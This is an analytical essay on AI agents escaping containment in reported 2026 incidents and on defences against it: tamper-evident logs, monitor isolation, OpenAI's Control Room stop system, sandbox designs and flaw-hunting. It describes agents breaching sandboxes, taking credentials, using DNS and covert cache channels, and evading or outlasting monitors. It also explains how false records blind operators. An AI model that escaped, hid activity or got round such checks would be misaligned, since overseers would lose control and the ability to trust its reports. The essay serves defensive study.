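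The agents kept finding new flaws, which is the strongest evidence for the capability reading. When OpenAI blocked one route, agents found another within about a day of the evaluations resuming. At Hugging Face, they combined stolen credentials with several flaws in a system they had not seen before. Recorded Future calls the individual techniques familiar but accepts that the agents' ability to choose and combine them without help was new. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered belonged to failed attempts, and a human intruder might have given up where the agents kept trying.

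The governance reading better explains why the incident lasted so long. The evaluation ended nearly two months after agents first used the server to reach the internet, and staff had let it continue after the alert of 27 June. The unpatched kernel flaw was also avoidable. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents but had focused less on research runs. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face.

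The two readings can both be true. If OpenAI had paused the evaluation on 27 June until it understood what the agents were doing, the July attack would probably not have happened. If the agents had been worse at finding flaws, the same careless setup might have produced little more than odd notes on a server. Better models therefore make the same mistake more harmful. A shared server that was a tolerable convenience in 2025 became a way out in 2026, and OpenAI has since removed it from the research environment.

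The models needed so little skill in Anthropic's incidents that the dispute is mostly over whether bad setup or bad behaviour caused them. Anthropic now accepts both explanations. TechSpot quotes it as admitting a "failure of operational security" and that its models are not "perfectly aligned".

### Skill and motive

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was working out what it could do. That fairly describes how the attack began, but it makes the agents sound too innocent, since METR found that many knew they had no permission.

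On 8 May, an agent at OpenAI tried and failed to get a file through the package server. On 26 May, agents with a similar aim succeeded and breached containment. They may have been more skilled, or they may have had better information and more attempts. In either case, the breach did not require a more dangerous goal.

Motive also matters, because it determines whether an agent uses its skill. Anthropic replayed its internal model's run with one change, telling the model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the test environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Reminders of the permitted targets were less reliable. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

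An AI agent can also do harm without breaking out of containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. A stronger sandbox would not have helped, because AISI had provided the access deliberately.

Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. An instruction to attack one system may well make a model more likely to attack another. But at OpenAI, the first known attempt to get out through the package server came from an agent that was supposed to fill in a spreadsheet. So operators cannot assume that only agents in hacking tests will attack their own containment.

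## What is lost when logs, monitors or stop controls can be tampered with?

Investigators could reconstruct the escapes of 2026 because detailed records survived. OpenAI had its agents' messages, and Anthropic could replay its models' runs step by step. But logs, monitors and stop controls are also software, so an agent that can break out of a sandbox may be able to attack them. What the operator loses depends on which of them fails.

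In a visible escape, the operator sees the agent leave its sandbox and can end the run, which limits the damage to what the agent does before then. One example is the OpenAI model that opened an unwanted pull request on GitHub. OpenAI paused the model's internal use, fixed the weaknesses it had exploited and then resumed limited use, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free*.

A false record is worse, because if the log omits or misstates what the agent did, the operator has no reason to end the run and doesn't know what to repair.

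When a stop fails, the operator knows what is happening but cannot end it in time. This happened at OpenAI on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query. A staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

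The delay seems to have done little harm. The agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post, and it asked for the capital of France in one of its 20 or more queries, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. But a similar delay could do more harm with a more aggressive agent. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI read 956 stored secrets about two hours and 40 minutes after the first alert.

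### Why a false record stops an operator from learning

Operators can correct only the failures they observe. Suppose a sandbox has ten ways out, and four of them leave no trace in the log. The operator finds and closes the other six, and the number of recorded escapes falls to zero. It would also fall to zero if the operator had closed all ten, so the operator can't tell from the log whether the sandbox is secure or still has four open routes. The operator may then give its agents more access because the record is clean.

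Training could make this worse. If a developer penalises the escape attempts it detects and rewards completed tasks, an undetected escape that helps complete a task still earns a reward. The model may then learn to use escape methods that go undetected, even without any intent to hide them.

A missed alert is less serious than a false record, because people can find what they missed by checking an accurate record later. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal and read both public and private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, when it reviewed its models' past activity. After the September run, OpenAI also found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, some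 of which the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. Some alerts had also been misread because an agent's failure to get the information it wanted was taken as a sign that it had not got out, even though its requests had reached the outside service. OpenAI could correct these mistakes weeks or months later because it still had accurate records. If the agents had been able to alter those records, the reviews might have found nothing.

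A record can also be misleading when nobody has altered it. Much of what a monitor reads is the model's written reasoning, which may leave things out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that omits it. Protecting the log from tampering does not help here, because the missing information was never in it. An operator therefore also needs records that do not depend on the agent's account, such as a list of network connections kept by a machine outside the sandbox.

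### When safeguards fail together

OpenAI says its layers of protection make it less dependent on any one of them, but layers that share a part can fail together. Suppose an operator has three safeguards, and each fails against 10% of serious escape attempts. The table shows how often all three would fail together under different assumptions. The figures are invented, but the differences between them follow from the arithmetic.

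| Assumption | Calculation | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1% |
| The same three, with a 2% chance of a shared fault that defeats them all | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 | About 2.1% |
| Four safeguards, with the same 2% chance of a shared fault | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0001 | About 2.0% |
| Three safeguards against an agent whose skill raises each failure rate to 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 21.6% |

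A shared fault could be a flaw in a kernel that runs the log, the monitor and the stop control, or an administrator's password that opens all three. Even a 2% chance of such a fault makes total failure about 21 times as likely. A fourth safeguard barely helps, because the shared fault would defeat that one too. The operator would gain much more by cutting the chance of a shared fault from 2% to 0.5%, which would bring the risk of total failure down to about 0.6%.

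The safeguards in the last row share no fault, but an agent that is very good at finding flaws is more likely to defeat each one, even if they have different makers and run on different machines. At a failure rate of 60%, the operator would need 14 independent safeguards to bring the risk back below 0.1%. Uncertainty about the agent's skill has a similar effect. If there is a 5% chance that the agent is this skilled, and otherwise each safeguard fails 10% of the time, the overall risk is about 1.2%. More than 90% of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the agent is this skilled.

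The best-known evidence against assuming independence comes from an experiment on ordinary software. In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams each write a program to the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority's answer if their outputs differ. This works well only if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption by running 27 independently written versions of one program through a million automated tests each. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, many versions failed in the same way on the same input. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

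The hope that redundant programs would fail independently came from hardware, where spare parts greatly improve reliability because components wear out separately. Programs do not wear out, and their design faults are there from the start, so the success of spare hardware does not automatically carry over to software, as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out. Programmers who work apart may still find the same parts of a problem difficult and make similar mistakes there.

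Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had studied. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the two responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. The experiment also did not show that extra versions are useless. *Probably not*, a set of University of Washington course notes, concludes that they may bring an additive but not a multiplicative benefit.

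Testing cannot easily settle whether safeguards are independent. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, argues that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required reliability is extremely high. Even to be 95% confident that all the safeguards fail together in no more than 0.1% of attempts to defeat them, an operator would need about 3,000 attempts without such a failure. The result would apply only to agents as skilled as the one tested.

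The experiment also measured accidental failures, whereas an agent can look for inputs that cause a failure. If programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places, an agent can search those places in every safeguard. It may still need a different exploit for each safeguard, which would slow it down. AI has made it much cheaper to write many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with this again. But if one AI model writes all the versions, they may share even more mistakes than programs written by different people. Similarly, a monitor built on the same model as the agent may overlook what the agent overlooks.

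Mediafax reports that after the September run, OpenAI added blocks at two levels, which the company describes as independent, and that either block should be enough to prevent such an escape. The second block adds less protection if the two have weaknesses in common, such as an account that can change the settings of both.

### Keeping the record accurate

The simplest way to protect a log is to keep it on another machine that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. The agent's host sends each entry there immediately. An agent that takes over its host can then stop sending entries or send false ones, but it can't change entries already sent. If the operator expects entries at regular intervals, they can also treat a gap as a warning.

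Cryptography can protect log entries that are still on the agent's host. In the late 1990s, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed an audit log for a machine that an attacker might later take over. The machine begins with a secret key, K₁, and a separate trusted machine keeps a copy. For the first entry, the machine uses K₁ to compute an authentication code, a short value that nobody can produce without the key. It then computes a new key, K₂ = H(K₁), and deletes K₁. H is a one-way function, easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The machine repeats this for every entry. Each code also depends on all the earlier entries, so removing or reordering them would invalidate the later codes.

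Suppose an agent takes over the machine after 499 entries. It finds K₅₀₀, the key for the next entry, in memory, but cannot work backwards to K₄₉₉ or any earlier key. If it changes one of the first 499 entries, it cannot compute a matching code, and the trusted machine will detect the change because it can derive every key from K₁. The log is therefore tamper-evident, but the agent can still destroy it.

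The scheme does not protect entries from 500 onwards, because the agent has the current key and can write anything. The log therefore preserves evidence of the break-in only if the machine recorded the relevant steps before the agent took control. A separate machine that records network traffic from outside can still provide reliable evidence after the agent takes control.

Storing logs on a separate machine does little good if the same credentials open both machines. The account that adds log entries should not have permission to delete them. Credentials for monitors and stop controls should never be on machines that agents use, as the keys left on OpenAI's package server showed. In August, OpenAI said it had begun to reduce standing privileges, which are rights an account holds even when it doesn't need them, and was improving how it collects and monitors security logs.

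### Protecting a monitor from what it reads

A monitor is exposed to attack because it has to read the agent's output. The software that opens the agent's files may contain a vulnerability, and if the monitor is a language model, text from the agent may influence its judgement. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for software that a model's output could compromise and for code that the model writes.

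A monitor therefore needs its own sandbox and very few rights. It has to read a copy of the agent's activity, raise alerts and request a stop, but it does not need credentials for other systems or an internet connection. An agent that takes over such a monitor can cause needless stops or suppress alerts, but it does not gain a route to other machines.

Suppressed alerts are the greater danger. An operator can partly guard against them by letting a run continue only while the monitor regularly reports that it is working. This catches a monitor that has crashed, but not one that sends false reports, so the operator also has to compare the reports with records from another source. Outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026.

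### Stopping a model at the point of output

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a stop control for all its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job using a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

When a researcher starts a job, such as a training run or an evaluation, the job's code registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. If the job involves agents, it must also have an approved safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the work is acceptably safe. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine, the program that runs the model. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a person or a monitor has issued a stop, Control Room refuses permission. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For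 Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the job's own code may keep running and requesting output, but the engine produces none.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is a poor place for a critical safeguard. Many teams write that code and change it often, while the engines have a small number of uniform code paths, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Like Anderson's reference monitor, this design checks every request. It also separates the check from the agent, which may control everything in its sandbox but still gets its next command from a model on another machine.

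The 35-second delay comes from caching. Asking Control Room about every request would create too much traffic, so the system can reuse a recent permission for a short time. A stopped job can therefore continue until that permission expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room is fail-closed. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* reports that if it breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it works again. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that this already applied to research on the most advanced models at the time of the announcement and would cover the rest within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, since Control Room can't stop a model whose engine never sends it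 a permission request.

An agent therefore gains nothing by crashing Control Room, except perhaps the chance to disrupt research. But a fail-closed design does not help if an attacker takes over the service and makes it approve jobs it should refuse. Such a takeover would be a shared fault like the one in the second row of the table, because every research job depends on Control Room. Control Room is easier to protect than hundreds of separate stop controls because it is central and has few functions, but a successful attack on it would also have greater consequences.

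### Thirty-five seconds and two and a half hours

With Control Room, and a monitor that ordered a stop as soon as it raised the alert, the agent in the September run would have had access to the chatbot for about 13 minutes instead of about two hours and 40 minutes. But CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the stop order arrives, so they do not include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide what to do.

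Those steps can take much longer. Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a concern, and staff then have another 30 minutes to clear the most serious alerts. An agent could therefore have an hour before the 35 seconds begin, even if everyone follows the rules. Letting the monitor trigger the stop would save far more time than eliminating the 35 seconds. OpenAI's system allows this, but each false alarm would then interrupt legitimate research. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many of the stops were false alarms, CIOL notes, and no independent test results are available.

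Programs that agents have installed on other machines, such as OpenAI's package server, can keep running after the model has stopped. An operator also needs a way to cut network connections. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) reports that Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommended a manual cut-off for risky tests. But cutting connections can't remove a program that is already running on someone else's computer.

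Control Room also stops only one job at a time. If agents in several jobs work together, as they did in July, stopping the job that triggered the alert leaves the others running. The operator then has to identify all the jobs involved or stop everything.

A stop control for models that customers use would have to reach much further. Stan reports that large models run in data centres around the world, and that their developer may not control all of those centres. OpenAI's public service has its own systems for taking models down, separate from Control Room. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in 2025 that software controls are not enough because they assume the hardware is secure and will carry out their commands. Ho wanted kill switches built into the computing clusters. A hardware switch would share fewer parts with the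 software it backs up, although somebody would still have to decide to use it.

Any stop control also needs regular testing, because operators seldom use it and may not notice if it stops working. On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order directing state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. The automatic stop at OpenAI failed two days later. A drill might have revealed the fault beforehand and would have given staff practice in deciding who should end the run.

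## How small and how isolated can containment be made?

Monitors and stop controls limit the damage once containment has begun to fail. An operator can also make failure less likely by giving the agent less to attack. Leaving a feature out of the sandbox prevents escapes through any flaw in that feature, even one that nobody has found.

Code size gives a rough idea of how much this helps. *Firecracker: Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (Agache and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Amazon engineers about their small hypervisor, puts QEMU at more than 1.4 million lines of code and Firecracker at about 50,000. Both also rely on KVM, which adds about 120,000. If one line in 10,000 contained a flaw an agent could escape through (an invented rate), QEMU and KVM together would have about 152 such flaws, and Firecracker and KVM about 17. An agent would have to search harder to find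 one of the 17, but it may need only one. If flaws occurred independently at this rate, a program would have to be shorter than about 7,000 lines to have a better than even chance of containing none.

Real flaws are unevenly distributed. Code that handles the agent's input is far more exposed than code that runs once at start-up, so an operator gains most by removing code the agent can reach.

### From a shared kernel to a separate computer

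An ordinary container has the least overhead of any kind of isolation. Programs in it run at nearly full speed because they call the host's kernel directly, but this also gives them a way to attack the kernel. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, though any one machine uses only a fraction of them. The kernel still offers programs more than 300 system calls, and Docker, the best-known container software, blocks only about 44 by default. In LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI*, Alex Zenla, whose company sells a hypervisor-based alternative, points out that when thousands of agents run on shared kernels, each one is another attacker against the same code.

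gVisor puts a second kernel in between. Its main part, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. When the agent's code makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it, and the Sentry handles it without the host where it can. Google's engineers wrote the Sentry in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors, and a filter allows it only a small set of calls to the host. An agent therefore has to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host kernel that it can reach through those few calls.

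This detour slows programs down. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) found that system calls took at least 2.2 times as long under gVisor as in an ordinary container, and that opening some files took 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked its file handling, so the second figure is out of date. Programs that mostly calculate and make few system calls slow down much less.

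A general virtual machine built on QEMU simulates many devices, some of them obsolete. Firecracker offers little more than a network card, a disk, a serial console and enough of a keyboard controller to restart the machine. It has no BIOS, can't move a running virtual machine to another host and can't boot Windows. Agache and colleagues could leave all this out because Amazon only needed to run customers' Linux programs. A Firecracker machine starts in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory overhead. The main loss was in disk speed, which reached about 13,000 operations a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000.

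If an agent takes over the Firecracker program itself, the jailer should still limit it to 24 kinds of system call. But Firecracker runs on an ordinary Linux host, and the flaw behind PwnEscape was in that host's kernel. gVisor and Firecracker both reduce how much of the host's kernel an agent can control directly, but *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali and colleagues, 2020) found that both caused the host to execute substantially more kernel code than native Linux did. The host still has to move data to disks and networks, and it also has to run the sandbox.

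On a physically separate machine, the agent shares no kernel, hypervisor or memory with the operator's other systems. Even if it takes over the whole computer, it still has to get out through the network connection. It might also alter the firmware, the low-level software that can survive the operator erasing the disk.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes physical separation further, with a design for buildings that run AI models behind strict internal partitions. Data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, connect the partitions, and engineers would formally verify the rules for moving data between them. RAND designed these centres to keep foreign governments from stealing or manipulating models, but the same barriers would hinder an agent inside. RAND thinks operators could build them with existing technology, but recommends them only for uses such as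 national security and emergency response, because they have little connectivity, run fixed software and admit few visitors.

| Isolation | What the agent can attack first | What the operator has to trust | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host kernel's system calls | The container software and the whole host kernel | Almost no speed |
| gVisor | The Sentry | gVisor and the host kernel | Speed, mainly in system calls and file access, and some compatibility |
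| General virtual machine | KVM and many simulated devices | QEMU (over 1.4 million lines), KVM (about 120,000) and the host kernel | Memory and start-up time |
| Firecracker | KVM and a few simulated devices | Firecracker (about 50,000 lines), KVM and the host kernel | Disk speed and support for unusual devices and systems |
| Separate machine | Its network connection and firmware | The network equipment and every service the machine may contact | A whole computer for each agent |

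The order of the rows reflects how the designs work more than how they perform in tests. Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare them with one another on the same benchmark. An operator also has to consider how well each system is maintained, because a container on a fully patched host may be safer than a virtual machine on a neglected one.

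### What a proof about a kernel covers

Anderson wanted a reference monitor small enough to verify completely. The best-known kernel to come close is seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. It is a microkernel, so it handles only basic jobs such as separating programs' memory, sharing processor time and passing messages. Drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs.

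Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets a specification. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do and proved that the C code does only what the specification allows. The proof covers every possible input and rules out several classes of flaw, including the memory errors that AI models have been so good at finding. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and verification found another 144.

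The proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of reusable tools. It has roughly 200,000 lines, or about 23 for every line of C. At that ratio, a proof for QEMU would need more than 30 million lines, even if QEMU were as easy to verify as a kernel designed for verification.

Klein and colleagues had to assume the correctness of the hardware, the assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions. They also assumed that no untrusted device could write directly to memory, since such a device would bypass the kernel. In 2011, Sewell and colleagues also proved that seL4 enforces integrity, which means that a program can't change data without permission. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein checked the compiled machine code against the C, so that a faulty compiler could no longer invalidate the result.

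Also in 2013, Murray and colleagues proved that seL4 can stop information from leaking between programs. This solves part of Lampson's confinement problem, but the proof requires a particular configuration, with a fixed schedule for sharing the processor, and doesn't cover covert channels that rely on timing.

The hardware assumption later turned out to be false for many processors. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let programs infer data they had no permission to read. A kernel can meet its specification on such a processor and still leak secrets. The proofs also apply only to particular processors and settings. For years they did not cover a kernel running across several processor cores, as kernels on cloud servers normally do.

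A proof about the kernel falls even further short of a proof about a whole containment system. Suppose OpenAI had run its agents on seL4 in July and connected the package server to the internet as before. The kernel would have kept the agents out of each other's memory, but it would still have let them send requests to the package server, as the configuration allowed, and let the server contact Hugging Face. The proof would not have covered the server's zero-days or the decision to connect the server to the internet.

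A verified kernel can contain an attacker who already controls a virtual machine running on it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a project funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to protect an unmanned helicopter. Engineers ran an ordinary Linux system in a virtual machine on top of seL4, a verified kernel, and gave professional testers control of that virtual machine. The testers could crash it but could not reach the rest of the helicopter's computer. They were people, working years before agents could write exploits. But even an agent better at writing exploits could not have used flaws that didn't exist, so it would have had to attack the parts that the engineers had only assumed to be correct.

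### OpenAI's offline world

OpenAI has tried to shrink a different part of the attack surface, the agent's connections to the outside. On 23 October 2026, it announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that its most advanced models no longer have live internet access during training or most evaluations.

The agents still have browsers, tools for operating a computer and places to run code, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. When an agent searches the web or opens a page, it gets a saved copy from what OpenAI calls an "offline world", a large indexed collection of web content. An agent can look for facts there and learn to use a website without affecting the real one. It can message only agents it is authorised to work with.

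OpenAI describes three layers of isolation. Sandboxes limit what the model's programs may do, virtual machines separate them from the underlying computer, and barriers around the network and cloud accounts cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* also reports identity checks, traffic filters and divisions within the network. In August, OpenAI had set a goal that an attacker who takes over one workload or supporting service should not be able to use it to reach the internet or another internal network. The shared package server's design did not meet that goal, and OpenAI has been removing shared services of this kind.

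Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July break-in, OpenAI reduced the number of outside connections to the cluster but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* says the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing depend on such connections. Some of the remaining openings therefore exist because OpenAI has to supervise the agents. OpenAI's red-teaming agents found weaknesses in almost all of the services it had kept.

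The offline world was already in use when an agent got out through DNS on 20 September, according to an OpenAI statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI now allows DNS lookups only for approved domains and record types. An environment built from saved pages is not offline if a supporting service still has a connection.

OpenAI wrote in August that the new standards had caused great cost and delay to its research, and that a significant number of jobs for its Astra models were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure environments. Agents are also limited in what they can learn from the saved web. A copy of a shop's website can show an agent where the order button is, but the button does nothing unless somebody builds a simulation. OpenAI sells agents that browse and make purchases, so it eventually needs its agents to work on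 the live web. It plans to keep the restrictions until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget it has not explained what those safeguards would have to achieve.

### How Anthropic contains Claude

A company can train a model in an invented environment, but an agent product has to reach its users' real files, so containing it mostly means choosing which files it can reach. Anthropic calls the damage an agent could do its "blast radius" and sets a different boundary for each of its three main agent products.

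In the chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. The agent can't access the user's computer, so little can go wrong there, but it also can't work on the user's files or keep a workspace between sessions.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on the developer's own machine. Because users paid little attention to its permission requests, Anthropic added a sandbox built on the operating system's own controls. The sandboxed agent can read files and write in the project's folder, but has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. The tighter isolation made the product more convenient because the agent could do less harm and so needed less supervision.

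Claude Cowork uses a full virtual machine because it is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge technical commands. The user chooses which folder the agent can see and whether it may change or delete files there. Passwords stay on the host. In the first version, the program that runs the agent was also inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could make exceptions to the rules. But Cowork stopped working altogether whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved that program out and kept the code that Claude executes inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal. It also moved some connected tools to the host, putting still more software outside the boundary, because many of them need to work with programs there.

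In two of Anthropic's failures, the isolation was sound but did not apply. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three ways for a downloaded project to run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by having Claude Code read a project's settings only after the user agrees. In the other failure, documents leaked through Anthropic's own approved domain. Anthropic now uses a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own access token. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because that is the only place software can tell where a request came from. It should stop Claude if a malicious file has misled it, but an agent with full control of the virtual machine might get around it.

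Anthropic published this account in May, before it searched its own tests for incidents, and has since restricted its models further. TechCentral.ie reports that the company recently ended live web access for internal evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

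### What isolation cannot separate

Virtual machines on one computer still share its hardware. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, and a program can tell whether data was there by how long a request takes. Two agents that share a cache can therefore signal to each other without using any connection the operator provided, as OpenAI's agents did in its tests. seL4's proofs leave out this and other covert channels. To address this, *Guillotine* proposes designing the hypervisor and the hardware together, so that the AI and the hypervisor do not share processor cores. The design also includes physical safeguards, such as a device that disconnects the network cables.

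An operator can avoid shared hardware by giving every agent its own computer, but the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board at OpenAI in July would have needed 1,200 computers. Some work, such as AI research, also needs graphics processors. According to LinuxInsider, a virtual machine often gets direct access to the graphics processor for speed, which bypasses the host's operating system. The operator then also has to trust the processor and its firmware.

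Setup errors are harder to remove, because more isolation does not correct a wrong rule. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 real denylists, which are lists of commands that an agent may not run. An automated tool looked for ways around them and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. An allowlist is usually safer because anything its author forgets stays forbidden. But Rashidi notes that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy itself. Rules at a large developer also keep changing. An OpenAI security engineer, whose posts InfoCom summarises, said thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments in which models train.

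Those researchers are also the reason developers don't disconnect their data centres. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that this would mean stationing research teams at the data centres. Adler doubted that the added security would justify the burden. The anonymous engineer was more optimistic and called sandboxing harder than it sounds but tractable. OpenAI later adopted a middle course in which researchers can still work remotely but the models can't reach the internet.

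Opinions also differ on how much of a sandbox's design an operator should publish. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who worked on *Guillotine*, said in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that a company has an understandable reason to keep the details secret, but that secrecy also means fewer people look for mistakes. The case for openness is stronger for standard components, which an agent may know from its training anyway.

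Finally, isolation can hide what a model is able to do. Dan Lahav runs Irregular, the testing company whose misconfigurations had let models onto the internet. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), he argues that some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, because testers can measure a threat only under conditions close to real ones. Irregular has an interest in defending such tests, but his point is fair, since an operator who underestimates a model will later choose too weak a sandbox for it. A detailed simulation could meet much of the need, but it is slow to build, and a model that recognises it as a simulation may behave differently.

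### Is sandboxing enough?

In a blog post on 30 September, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, describes a danger that strongly isolating each agent does not remove. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green identifies the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another, in the messages between OpenAI's agents. One half is a message that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that passes the message to the next.

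Personal agents such as Meta's Muse run separately, but they already have the connections such a worm would need, because they read and write email, shared documents and chat messages. Even a perfect hypervisor under each agent would not stop the worm, because it would spread through channels the agents have to use. Green notes that OpenAI has published evidence that models will pass on self-replicating instructions, but that nobody has yet seen such an attack outside a laboratory. By this argument, sandboxing is not enough for any agent whose job is to communicate. The operator also has to limit what agents accept from one another and what each can do after reading something hostile.

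Others see the July break-in as evidence of one bad sandbox more than of a problem with sandboxes in general. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that the incident would have gone very differently with proper access controls and separate privileges. The article recommends a scale that rates each layer of a sandbox from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, for a limit that follows from the structure of the system. A rule that the agent can ignore scores 1, which would help buyers notice a "sandbox" that relies on the agent's compliance. But limits that the kernel enforces irreversibly score 3, even though a kernel flaw can defeat them, so the scale is better at identifying careless design than at measuring resistance to an agent that finds zero-days.

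There is good evidence that isolation works when operators apply it. In July, OpenAI's network controls blocked a direct connection even from an agent that had taken over its virtual machine, and the model that Trail of Bits tested did not escape from Firecracker.

Most operators also face an easier problem than OpenAI does. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats instructions hidden in files and web pages as the main threat to coding agents. It requires limits on network connections and bans on writing outside the project's folder and changing configuration files, but only recommends a separate kernel. These priorities make sense for a company whose agent fixes bugs for an hour at a time. Such an agent has little reason to attack a hypervisor, and a hidden instruction is more likely to make it steal a password that somebody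 left where it could read it.

For that company, a small and promptly updated virtual machine is probably enough if the network rules are enforced outside it and no valuable credentials are inside. The case for relying on one is much weaker for a developer that trains the most capable models in thousands of parallel runs, because a rare escape attempt becomes likely at that scale and those agents are best able to find a new flaw. The case is weakest for personal agents, because their operators can remove old device drivers and unused system calls but not access to the inbox, which the agents need for their work.

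## Can developers find the flaws first, and can testing show that none are left?

Even the smallest sandbox will probably have some flaws. The operator can search for them with the same kind of AI that might exploit them. The operator has the advantage of knowing the source code and settings, and it can attack a copy of the sandbox without having to avoid detection. If it develops its own models, it can also use each new one before outsiders can. But an agent may need only one flaw to escape, so the operator has to fix nearly all of them.

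### A simple model of the race

Suppose a sandbox has N flaws that would let an agent out, and the operator has fixed d of them. An attacker finds a of the N flaws at random, without knowing which ones the operator has fixed. Each find has a d/N chance of being useless, so the chance that at least one of them still works is about

1 − (d/N)^a.

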